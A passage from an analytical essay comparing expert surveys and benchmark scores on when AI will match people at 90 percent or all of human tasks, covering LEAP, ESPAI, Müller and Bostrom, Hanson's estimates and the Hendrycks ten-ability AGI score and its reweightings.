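The median expert is still much more cautious than the heads of the leading AI companies. According to Murphy and colleagues, those leaders had predicted human-level or superhuman AI by some point between 2026 and 2029. The leaders were not using LEAP's definition, which may explain part of the gap. In the same survey, the median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Many panelists apparently expect AI to perform well in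 one occupation long before it does so in every desk job.

LEAP has no earlier forecast to compare with the 2050 date. Wave 8 did repeat one broader question from the summer of 2025, in which panelists rated AI's impact by 2040 against that of past technologies. They used the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Among panelists who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The changes were modest, and 74 percent of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. But if views on AGI moved in the same direction, the same panel would have given a date later than 2050 if asked in 2025.

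The next two surveys had other themes. Wave 9, in May and June 2026, was about major risks. Wave 10 was about benefits, as the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* suggests. Murphy and colleagues plan to start repeating old questions in the panel's second year, so a repeat of the AGI question may show whether the 2050 forecast has changed.

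### Forecasting what the panel will think

Panelists forecast when more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists, not when it will exist. The institute uses a panel vote because some questions have no official answer. For example, no authority will announce that a machine has passed in every desk job. The vote gives the institute a definite result that it can use to score forecasts and award prizes.

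A similar question caused the trouble in 2025 over the "rapid" progress scenario, when the institute reported a forecast share of panelists as though it were a probability. Critics also suspected that many panelists had answered a different question from the one LEAP asked. LEAP had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid", which is easy to confuse with how likely rapid progress is, or how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common answer. At least one superforecaster admitted to having answered one of these other questions.

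The same beliefs can produce very different answers. A panelist might think rapid progress has a 20 percent chance, and expect 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 percent to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. Her answer to the first question would be 20 percent. For the third, she might give the average share she expects, which is 26 percent (0.2 × 90 plus 0.8 × 10), or the most likely share, which is 10 percent. LEAP scores such forecasts by the square of the error, which makes 26 percent her best answer, but few people would do that calculation in the middle of a long survey.

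The researchers corrected the wording in their report and in *Introducing LEAP*, but they defended the question itself. They argued that people have less reason to be careful with a forecast nobody can score, and that a whole panel's judgment is more trustworthy than any one member's. If a panelist would call progress rapid whatever happened, his own opinion would be of little use, but his forecast of what his colleagues would say might still be informative. The researchers also pointed out that the report's main findings did not depend on this question.

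Those are reasonable arguments for including a question that the institute can score, but a forecast of a vote doesn't show what the experts themselves believe, because it mixes their views about AI with their views about the voters. The critics suggested asking both how likely the scenario is and how the panel will vote. The first question would show what the experts think, and the second would let the institute measure their accuracy.

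The most serious part of the criticism does not apply to Wave 8. In that wave, panelists gave the probability that a majority of the panel would agree that AGI exists. An answer of 80 percent is therefore a probability, and the arithmetic in the table above is valid. None of that arithmetic would be valid if panelists had instead forecast the share of the panel that would agree.

The answer still combines a belief about whether AGI will exist with a belief about whether the panel will judge correctly. Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AGI will exist before 2100. She also thinks the panel would recognise it 95 percent of the time if it existed, and would wrongly declare it 20 percent of the time if it did not. Her answer should be 72.5 percent, with 66.5 points from the panel correctly recognising AGI and 6 from the panel wrongly declaring it. With a deadline as distant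 as 2100, the probability changes little unless she thinks the panel is very unreliable.

The dates are more vulnerable. Agreement could come years late, since someone would have to compare the system with leading professionals in a great many occupations before a careful panelist could vote yes. It could also come too early, because few panelists would check every occupation and a majority might declare that AGI exists because the systems they use seem clever enough. The word "every" would then have little influence on the vote.

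Experts can disagree even about what AI can already do. In the dispute over the 2025 question, one critic put the chance that AI would have the "slow" scenario's capabilities by the end of 2030 below one in a thousand, while the researchers reported that other people thought AI already had them. If informed people can interpret one description of AI so differently, a majority may take a long time to form.

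It is also unclear who would vote. The institute has committed to at least three years of surveys, but the middle date in the forecast is 24 years away. The experts who answered the first survey were 37 years old on average, so in 2065 they would be about 77. Panelists presumably imagined a future group of experts much like themselves, or ignored the vote and forecast AGI. If most ignored the vote, the results are closer to what a reader wants to know, but the institute would be scoring panelists on a question they hadn't answered.

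The results bear directly, though only to a limited extent, on the claim about 90 percent. A system that meets LEAP's definition of AGI can do at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and therefore at least 90 percent of all such tasks together. AI could also reach 90 percent overall without meeting the definition, because it could fall short of that share in dozens of occupations. So if the panel's vote would match the facts, an expert who gives AGI a 40 percent chance by 2050 should give at least a 40 percent chance to AI reaching 90 percent overall. LEAP did not ask about that easier milestone, so it is unknown how much higher the estimate would be.

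## When do researchers expect AI to match people at every task?

In the largest surveys, AI researchers forecast when machines will be able to do every task, rather than 90 percent of tasks. The aggregate forecast in the 2023 ESPAI was an even chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machines that can do every task can also do 90 percent of them, so anyone who accepts that forecast should give "90 percent of tasks" at least an even chance by 2047.

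### Does "every task" guarantee 90 percent?

The argument works only if the standard for "every task" is at least as strict as the standard for "90 percent of tasks". HLMI, as AI Impacts defines it, is strict enough for the 2018 and 2019 surveys. Machines that beat human workers at every task also match a typical human, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues required in 2018, and on any natural reading they beat the median paid worker, as Zhang and colleagues required in 2019. But HLMI allows any number of machines to share the work, so it does not guarantee the 2018 scenario in which one broadly capable system does 90 percent of tasks.

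The ESPAI organisers told respondents to ignore aspects of tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member, while the 2018 survey counted all paid tasks. If being human were essential to more than a tenth of paid tasks, HLMI could arrive before machines could do 90 percent of them, though that share seems implausibly high.

HLMI could arrive without AGI as LEAP defines it. Thousands of separate machines that exist only in laboratories could together count as HLMI, but LEAP's definition requires a single system that is on sale and beats the 90th-percentile professional. LEAP's date could therefore be later than the ESPAI date of 2047.

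ESPAI respondents also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". People who repeat the 90 percent claim rarely mention that condition. Suppose a respondent gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047 under this assumption, but saw a 10 percent chance of a war or pandemic bad enough to prevent HLMI by then. Her overall estimate would be 45 percent.

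Even where the argument holds, it gives only the latest date by which AI would reach 90 percent, not how much sooner that would happen. The 2018 respondents put 25 years between 90 and 99 percent of tasks, but that gap cannot be applied to the 2023 survey's date of 2047, because subtracting 25 years gives 2022, a year before that survey took place.

The argument also assumes that people answer surveys more consistently than they do. In 2023, respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave a later date for automating the work of surgeons than for machines doing every task, and a much later one, 2116, for automating all occupations. A consistent respondent would give machines at least an even chance of doing 90 percent of tasks by 2047, but it is less certain that the actual respondents would have.

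### Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013

The argument fails for an older survey that people often cite alongside ESPAI, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). It defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. "Most" could mean anything above half. If machines could do 55 percent of professions completely and half the tasks in each of the others, they would cover about 78 percent of tasks, assuming every profession has the same number of tasks.

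The wording was vague partly because Müller and Bostrom were being cautious. They thought it unclear whether intelligence could be measured on a single scale, so they asked about professions instead. They also avoided familiar terms such as "artificial general intelligence", which might have associated the questionnaire with a particular camp. One expert still wrote back, unable to say what a "typical human" was. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should perhaps have specified what "most" meant, and whether they meant most professions or the professions in which most people work.

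The survey received 170 responses from four groups. People in more than one group answered once but were counted in each. The table gives the median year for each probability.

| Group | Responses | 10 percent chance | 50 percent chance | 90 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Attendees of two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
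| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Authors among the 100 most cited in AI | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom give "around 2040-2050" as the date for a 50 percent chance, the range of the four group medians. The median for all respondents is at the early end of that range, largely because the AGI attendees supplied 42 percent of the responses. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the AI researcher Toby Walsh objected that only the 29 highly cited authors were leading experts. His objection matters more for the 50 percent date than for the 90 percent date. Those authors put the first at 2050 and the second at 2070, which is earlier than the 90 percent median for all respondents.

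Respondents could also tick a box marked "never" if they thought the probability would never reach a given level. Two did so for 10 percent, seven for 50 percent and 28, about one respondent in six, for 90 percent. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, which makes little difference to the 50 percent date. Including the 28 answers for 90 percent would move the median from about the 71st earliest answer to about the 85th, so the median of 2075 is too early by an unknown number of years.

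In their conclusion, Müller and Bostrom wrote that experts think AI will probably reach "overall human ability" by 2040 to 2050. Someone who read only that sentence would reasonably think it meant far more than most professions. Both their survey and the 2023 ESPAI use the abbreviation HLMI, which has caused further confusion. In their 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues attach Müller and Bostrom's wording about "most human professions" to the 2023 ESPAI results. A reader of the review would think the 2047 forecast was for a much easier milestone than it was, one that does not guarantee that AI can do 90 percent of tasks.

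### A 2006 poll about human intelligence itself

Müller and Bostrom also published results from a poll worded more like the 90 percent claim than any ESPAI question is. In 2006, the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College, held 50 years after the workshop that launched the field, polled the audience with wireless voting devices. The audience included prominent AI researchers, graduate students and a few theoreticians. The organisers asked when, at the earliest, machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence".

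Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". The other 23 (19 percent) thought it could happen within 50 years, or by 2056. Nine of them thought it could happen within 25 years.

These answers are far more sceptical than those Müller and Bostrom collected six years later. The audiences differed, and views may have changed in between, so the difference in wording may not be the main reason. But "every aspect of human intelligence" could include things that no profession requires. A person might believe that machines will do most jobs but doubt that they will ever have a sense of humour. The poll is a reason to be careful about treating forecasts about work as forecasts about intelligence. It is also 20 years old, and many of the respondents may have changed their minds.

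### The three ESPAI surveys

ESPAI is the best source for tracking how these forecasts have changed, because AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) kept almost all of the questions from 2016 and 2022, and all three surveys used the same definition of HLMI. The table shows the aggregate forecasts that Grace and colleagues report.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
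| Answers to the HLMI question | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| 10 percent chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50 percent chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Years from the survey to a 50 percent chance | 45 | 37 | 24 |

Unlike the other two figures, the 2016 figure of 259 includes some answers that the researchers may later have discarded as invalid. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) gives 2059 instead of 2060 as the date for an even chance. The unrounded forecast was 36.6 years, so the difference is unimportant.

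The forecast barely changed between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts described the timeline as about eight years shorter, because HLMI was forecast to be 45 years away in 2016 and 37 years away in 2022. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the predicted date moved only about two years, from 2061 to 2059.

The date by which respondents expected a 10 percent chance moved four years later between 2016 and 2022, then two years earlier in 2023. It was therefore two years later in 2023 than in 2016, although the date for an even chance was 14 years earlier. Respondents in 2023 put much more of the probability in the 2030s and 2040s than respondents in 2016 did.

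If "a few decades" means 30 years, the 2023 forecast comes closer to supporting the 90 percent claim than the 2019 forecast does. Respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of matching people at every task within 24 years, so the chance of it matching them at 90 percent or more of tasks within 30 years should be above one half. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues' respondents put the chance of more than 90 percent of tasks by 2050 at only 34 percent.

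### Why the forecast moved by 13 years

The 2022 survey closed in early August, and the 2023 survey ran in October. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, thousands of people signed public letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulating it. The obvious explanation for the earlier date is that researchers saw AI improve faster than they had expected. Grace and colleagues mention these events, but they did not ask respondents why they chose their dates.

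Grace and colleagues did test several less interesting explanations, including chance, since each survey reached only some of the researchers in the field. They took the half of respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, set aside the most extreme answers, and compared the averages. The 2023 average was about 12.5 years earlier, with a margin of error of roughly five years either way, and a difference that large would almost never arise by chance.

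The sample had also changed. In 2022 the organisers invited authors from two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. If the newcomers expected faster progress in AI, the forecast could have moved without anyone changing their mind. But in the 2023 data, the forecast date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI differed by only about three months between people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and people who had not.

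The format of the question does not explain the change either. People who give probabilities for fixed years tend to imply later dates, so a smaller share of them in 2023 would have made the combined forecast earlier. But even this group's 2023 forecast put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years for both question formats combined in 2022. The researchers also changed how they handled answers of "never". In 2022 they replaced "never" with the latest year anyone else had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. That change could only have made the 2023 forecast later, and they found that the exact number made no difference.

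So the respondents in 2023 do seem to have held different views from those in 2022, but it is less clear that they formed those views by watching AI improve at particular tasks. For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the date by which respondents gave AI an even chance of success moved earlier by only one year on average, and for 11 tasks it moved later. Most of these tasks were expected in less than ten years, which left less room for a large change, but one year is still very little compared with 13.

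Respondents did not report much more acceleration, either. In 2023, 60 percent said progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, compared with 56 percent in 2022 and 67 percent in 2016, when the forecast date for HLMI was 2061.

ChatGPT may have changed respondents' minds about generality. A researcher who had expected separate systems for translation, essays and programming would have seen one system attempt all three. That could lead them to expect AI to match people at every task much sooner, without changing their forecast for any single task. Alternatively, few respondents may work out an HLMI date from particular tasks, and their answers may follow the general mood about AI, which had changed a great deal by October 2023. The published results are compatible with both explanations.

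If the mood explanation is right, the 2047 date is less trustworthy, because moods can swing back. Under either explanation, the opinions behind that date will be three years old at the end of 2026, and the forecast could easily have moved again since 2023, given that it moved by one year over six years and then by 13 years in 14 months.

### How many researchers is "many"?

An aggregate forecast of 50 percent by 2047 is the average of the probabilities implied by researchers' individual answers, not the share of researchers who expect HLMI by then. The average would be 50 percent if every researcher thought HLMI had an even chance of arriving by 2047, or if half thought it 90 percent likely and the other half 10 percent.

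For the average to reach 50 percent by 2047, at least a third of respondents must have implied a chance of 25 percent or more by that year. With fewer, the average would have fallen short even if all of them had been certain. A third of the 1,714 people who answered is about 570, which is "many" by most standards, but people who give something a 25 percent chance do not expect it to happen.

The best summary of individual researchers' dates comes from Roser, though it covers the 2022 survey rather than the larger one in 2023. Of 356 experts, half put the date for a 50 percent chance of HLMI before 2061, and 90 percent put it within the next 100 years. The other 10 percent gave a later date or thought the chance would never reach 50 percent.

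In 2022, about half of the researchers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within roughly 39 years. A version of the 90 percent claim was therefore already defensible for tasks, if "many" can mean half, "expect" can mean an even chance and "a few decades" can mean four. The share would have been smaller with a limit of 30 years, and smaller still if "expect" also required a higher probability, such as 75 percent.

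Roser also compared these answers with the 2018 and 2019 surveys. In all three, more than half of the experts gave an even chance that human-level AI would arrive before some point in the 2060s. He notes that the surveys used different definitions of human-level AI, so their results agree less closely than they appear to on a single chart.

The share of researchers who gave early dates was probably larger in 2023, since the whole forecast had moved earlier. But individual forecasts still varied widely. In the chart that Grace and colleagues published, the band around the forecast is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. The band shows how precisely the average could be estimated, not how much researchers agreed, and it narrowed because far more people took part.

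Respondents seem only partly aware of how much they disagree. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their views on when HLMI would exist differed from those of the typical AI researcher. Forty-four percent answered "not much", 46 percent "a moderate amount" and only 10 percent "a lot". Predictions ranged from a few years away to never, so there may be no typical view.

### Newer surveys

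The 2023 ESPAI has remained the standard source for an HLMI date, and Sarma and colleagues still relied on it in April 2026. More recent surveys of researchers have often covered attitudes instead. RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes one in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The team said the value of the answers was not in their predictive power.

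Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey, possibly the same one, in which 51 percent of researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24 percent disagreed. Tech Brew describes AGI as a system that performs at least as well as humans at most tasks, and notes that the question included no date. A researcher could therefore agree while expecting AGI to take 300 years, or disagree that it is inevitable while giving it an even chance of arriving by 2050.

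Surveys that anyone can join have produced much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports a median of 2030 among earlier participants in an annual online forecasting exercise for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. This milestone excludes physical work, so it is easier to reach than HLMI in ESPAI. The participants chose to take part in an exercise about rapid AI progress, so their median is poor evidence of what researchers in general expect. Participants were about right on how quickly AI systems would improve on standard tests in 2025, but underestimated how fast AI revenue would grow.

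## How much of human ability is AI said to cover already?

Published estimates of how much AI already covers are percentages of different things. The 2012 estimate, 5 to 10 percent, is a share of a distance; the 2018 estimate, 21.5 percent, is a share of paid tasks; and the 2025 estimate, 57 percent, is a score on tests of mental ability. The rise from one to the next is therefore not a record of steady progress, and a line drawn through them would not show when AI will reach 90 percent.

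### Robin Hanson's question

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that AI had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level abilities in 20 years, at least in the areas he knew best. At a 2012 conference of AI researchers who specialise in probability, he asked a few people who had been in the field for 20 years. They roughly agreed, and had not noticed progress speeding up.

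Hanson kept asking researchers he met at conferences, workshops and private events until 2017. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) puts the total at about 15 experts. The sample is very small and limited to people Hanson happened to meet, with only one respondent for most subfields.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists 14 later answers that fit the question, and eight of them were 5 or 10 percent. Melanie Mitchell, for example, said 5 percent for analogical reasoning. The others varied widely. Aaron Dollar said less than 1 percent for robotic grasping, and Claire Cardie said 20 percent for natural language processing. Two people said that programs for constraint satisfaction (problems such as drawing up a timetable without clashes) had reached or passed human level 20 years earlier.

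The answers to Hanson's question are shares of the distance to human ability that remained at the start of the 20 years, not shares of human ability itself. If AI had 30 percent of human ability in 1992 and then covered a tenth of the remaining 70 points, it would have had 37 percent by 2012, but the answer would be 10 percent.

### From 380 years to 42

If AI covers 10 percent of the distance in 20 years, its pace is 0.5 percentage points a year, and the remaining 90 points take 90 ÷ 0.5 = 180 years. If it covers 5 percent in 20 years, its pace is 0.25 points a year, and the remaining 95 points take 380 years. Hanson concluded that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

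The result is very different if progress speeds up. Suppose the pace starts at 0.5 points a year and doubles every decade.

| Years from the start | Points per year | Total covered by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10 to 20 | 1 | 15 |
| 20 to 30 | 2 | 35 |
| 30 to 40 | 4 | 75 |
| 40 to 42 | 8 | About 90 |

If the pace doubles every decade, AI covers the remaining 90 points in about 42 years instead of 180. It would take between 37 and 38 years if the pace rose smoothly instead of jumping once a decade. Starting from 0.25 points a year, the same doubling covers 95 points in about 52 years. Answering 5 percent instead of 10 therefore adds 200 years at a constant pace, but only about ten with doubling.

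The doubling would be hard to notice while it was happening. After 20 years AI has covered 15 of the 90 points, an average of 0.75 a year. At that rate the remaining 75 points would take another 100 years, but in the table they take 22.

Nobody in Hanson's sample proposed a doubling every decade, so the 42-year figure is an illustration, not a forecast. The answers do contain some evidence of acceleration, though. The summary on AI Impacts' page reports that only one person had observed any, but the table lists four. The summary was probably accurate when the page appeared in 2014 and nobody updated it. Three of the four answered in 2015 or 2016 and dated the change to the previous two to five years, when neural networks were spreading through the field.

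Assuming a constant pace is also less cautious than it looks. In the 20 years before 2012, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If that growth took AI 5 percent of the way to human level, and every further 5 percent needed another thousandfold increase, the remaining 19 steps would require a 10^57-fold increase in computing power, which no one could achieve. Either progress would stop long before human level, or later steps need a much smaller increase.

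Language gives a rough test of whether the pace has stayed constant. Cardie estimated in 2013 that natural language processing had come 20 percent of the way to human level in 20 years. At that pace, it would reach human level in 2093. In 2025, *A Definition of AGI* gave OpenAI's language model GPT-5 full marks for reading and writing, judged against a well-educated adult. The 2093 date now looks far too late, although researchers in the subfield study more than those tests cover.

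### The same question in ESPAI

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers a version of Hanson's question. They estimated how far the area they had worked in longest had moved towards human-level performance since they started, however recently that was.

AI Impacts assumed a constant pace of progress and used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out those in which an area was already at or beyond human level. The median projection was human-level performance in 2056, 36 years after 2020. The same calculation on Hanson's answers gives 2392.

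Experience explains at least part of this gap. The median projection was 2044 among respondents with less than ten years in their area and 2106 among those with at least ten. Only eight people had the 20 or more years in their area that Hanson required, and their median was 2162.

These dates may exaggerate how much veterans and newcomers disagreed. If a researcher says her area has come 12 percent of the way in 20 years, the projected date is about 2162. If another says 15 percent in five years, it is about 2044. The percentages are nearly the same, but the first covers a period four times as long. Both researchers could be right about what they had seen if most of the progress was recent. It is also possible that people asked how far a field has come toward a distant goal tend to name a small percentage without thinking much about how many years it covers, in which case the projected date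 depends mainly on how long the respondent has worked in the field.

The 2056 date combines very different projections from two groups. AI Impacts notes that it matches the median date respondents gave when asked directly about HLMI, but the match may be a coincidence. The projection also assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median area of AI research reaches human level, even though AI would still fall short of people in half the areas.

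The 2023 survey repeated the question, and Grace and colleagues report a median projection of 19 years, which points to 2042. That is 14 years earlier than the 2016 result. The direct HLMI forecast moved earlier by about the same amount between those surveys, so respondents' estimates of progress in their own areas changed along with their forecasts. Their dates for individual tasks, by contrast, hardly changed between 2022 and 2023.

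### Can anyone check the 2018 estimates?

In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected estimates of AI's task coverage. The medians were 21.5 percent for that year, 40 percent for 2023 and 60 percent for 2028, a rise of about four percentage points a year. If that pace continued after 2028, AI would reach 90 percent in about 2036, seven years before the median date by which the same respondents gave it an even chance of reaching that level.

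Some of the wide disagreement among respondents was about what technology could already do in 2018. The questionnaire defined what counted as a task but didn't list any tasks, so each respondent had to imagine the whole economy and guess. Someone who counted every task that a laboratory could automate with enough effort would give a much higher figure than someone who counted only what existing products could do.

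For 2018 and 2023, most answers were towards the low end with a tail of high ones, and for 2028 the pattern was reversed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw agreement in this shift, but it is agreement that the percentage would rise and does little to support any particular figure.

In principle, somebody could now check the forecast of 40 percent for 2023. They would need a list of all paid tasks, a rule for counting them, and tests comparing the systems that existed in 2023 with a typical human. The choice of list, rule and tests would affect the result, and the respondents made their forecasts without seeing any of them.

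Studies of only part of the economy are not enough to establish what share of all paid tasks AI can do. Mertens and colleagues found a success rate of just over 70 percent on text-based tasks. We can generously treat this as 70 percent of such tasks covered and assume that AI can do nothing else. AI would then cover 35 percent of all paid tasks if half of them were text-based, and 56 percent if four fifths were. Even with good data on text-based tasks, a checker could put the total on either side of 40 percent by changing one assumption.

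### A score for ten mental abilities

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors proposed a way to test an AI system and score it as a percentage. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". A system that fully meets this definition scores 100 percent.

The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which describes how human abilities are related. For about a century, psychologists have given people many kinds of mental test and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Based on these results, the theory arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of words, at the bottom.

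Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each 10 points, divided among narrower skills. Long-term memory storage, for example, has four points for linking pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for recalling things exactly. A typical test is to ask a system to recall a grocery list the user mentioned earlier. Graders have no fixed set of questions and can use the best tests available at the time, so two graders may give the same system different scores.

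| Area (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

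A third of the 30-point rise came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage because they could not keep learning after their training ended. Both also got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

The 57 percent refers to a narrower range of abilities than "human intelligence" might suggest. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), a standard version of the psychological theory has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors left out six physical or sensory ones, such as touch and smell, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the senses and body. They also did not intend the score to predict how much work AI could automate.

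### Newer models

No one appears to have published a ten-area score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, used the 2025 scores. The 57 percent score is over a year old, and current models would very probably score higher.

It is harder to say how much higher a newer model would score. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares Astra's results with many proposed tests of general intelligence and notes that none is generally accepted. Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, but this would not raise the ten-area score because GPT-5 already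 had full marks in mathematics. Any gains would have to come from the areas where GPT-5 was weak.

Memory would be difficult to grade because a grader has to decide whether software that helps a system remember is part of the system. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which systems explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the organisers' standard software and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

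*A Definition of AGI* takes a strict view of such aids, calling them "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. For example, a model with a very large working memory can reread everything a user has told it instead of learning it. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that this takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. People also rely on diaries and filing cabinets, but they can learn without them.

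### Are the ten areas equally important?

The equal weights do not come from psychological theory. Hendrycks and his co-authors chose them to reward breadth and acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which predates the argument over AGI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests and weight the results. It credits the framework with fixing its ten areas in advance, so nobody can declare a system generally intelligent by picking the areas where it does well.

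Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights treat every weakness as equally serious. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason given time, but a system that retains nothing cannot build on experience. He proposes giving more weight to abilities more closely tied to general intelligence in people. His illustrative weights range from 14 percent for reasoning to 6 percent for speed. Applying them to the published results raises GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64 percent.

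His weights give long-term memory storage only 7 percent, so a system without it would lose fewer points than under equal weights, even though this is the failure that worries him most. The problem is probably with the human data, which record how abilities vary together among people. Nearly all people can form lasting memories, so the data provide little information about a mind that cannot. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes the related point that such statistics describe an association between test results, not a mechanism inside the mind.

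Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. A model might score 70 percent for reasoning today and 30 percent on similar problems tomorrow, but the published score would include only the 70. He suggests repeating the tests after a delay and without outside aids.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, changes the averaging instead of the weights. In an ordinary average, a strength in one area can make up for a total failure in another. Fourati uses a family of averages in which a number p controls how far this is possible:

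M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores in the ten areas. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, weak areas lower the result more, and when p is zero (where the formula becomes the geometric mean) or negative, a single zero score makes the result zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the calculation from failing. The final score is the average of M(p) for all values of p from −1 to 1.

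On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7 percent and GPT-5 scores 24 percent. (Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary average as 58 percent, one point above the published total.) The range of p is a choice, just as equal weighting is. A system that scores zero in one area gets almost nothing from the negative half of the range, so its total cannot exceed about 38 percent, however well it does in the other areas.

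### Would a score of 90 be 90 percent of human intelligence?

A system that is perfect in nine of the ten areas but has no long-term memory storage would score 90 percent. *A Definition of AGI* uses this example as a warning, describing such a system as "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'", and recommends publishing the ten separate results alongside the total. The table compares this system with GPT-5 and with one that scores 90 percent in every area. The figures for the two imaginary systems follow from each method's rules.

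| Method | GPT-5 | Nine perfect areas, no memory storage | 90 percent in every area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 57 | 90 | 90 |
| Reynolds' illustrative weights | 64 | 93 | 90 |
| Fourati's measure | 24 | 38 | 90 |

The forgetful system has nine of the ten abilities on the list. The abilities depend on one another, though, so losing one removes more than a tenth of what a person can do with all ten. The system could answer a legal question or correct an essay as well as anybody, but it could not learn its colleagues' names, improve at a job through practice or remember on Tuesday what it had tried on Monday unless someone gave it notes.

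The number of human tasks the system could do would therefore depend on how long they take. It might manage nearly all tasks that take a person an hour, but far fewer of those that take months. An employer with thousands of short, separate jobs might hardly notice the missing memory, while a research group might find the system useless as a colleague.

So the system's claim to cover 90 percent of human intelligence would depend on how the results are weighted. Other rules for combining the same test results give scores of 38 and 93. The system that scores 90 percent in every area has a much better claim because its score is the same whichever method is used, though that score still covers only what these ten areas test.

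Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, has made a forecast using this score that resembles the 90 percent claim more closely than most survey questions do. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), he estimates a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. A system without long-term memory could not pass that threshold, because it can score at most 90 percent.

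A simple projection gives nearly the same date. The total rose 30 points in the 29 months between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that pace it would pass 95 percent in the autumn of 2028. But the projection assumes that memory storage will improve, and memory storage contributed nothing to that rise. Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering can probably close the other gaps, while memory will need a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024. The forecast is one person's opinion, and it depends heavily on when that breakthrough comes.

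## How much does the wording of a question change the forecast?

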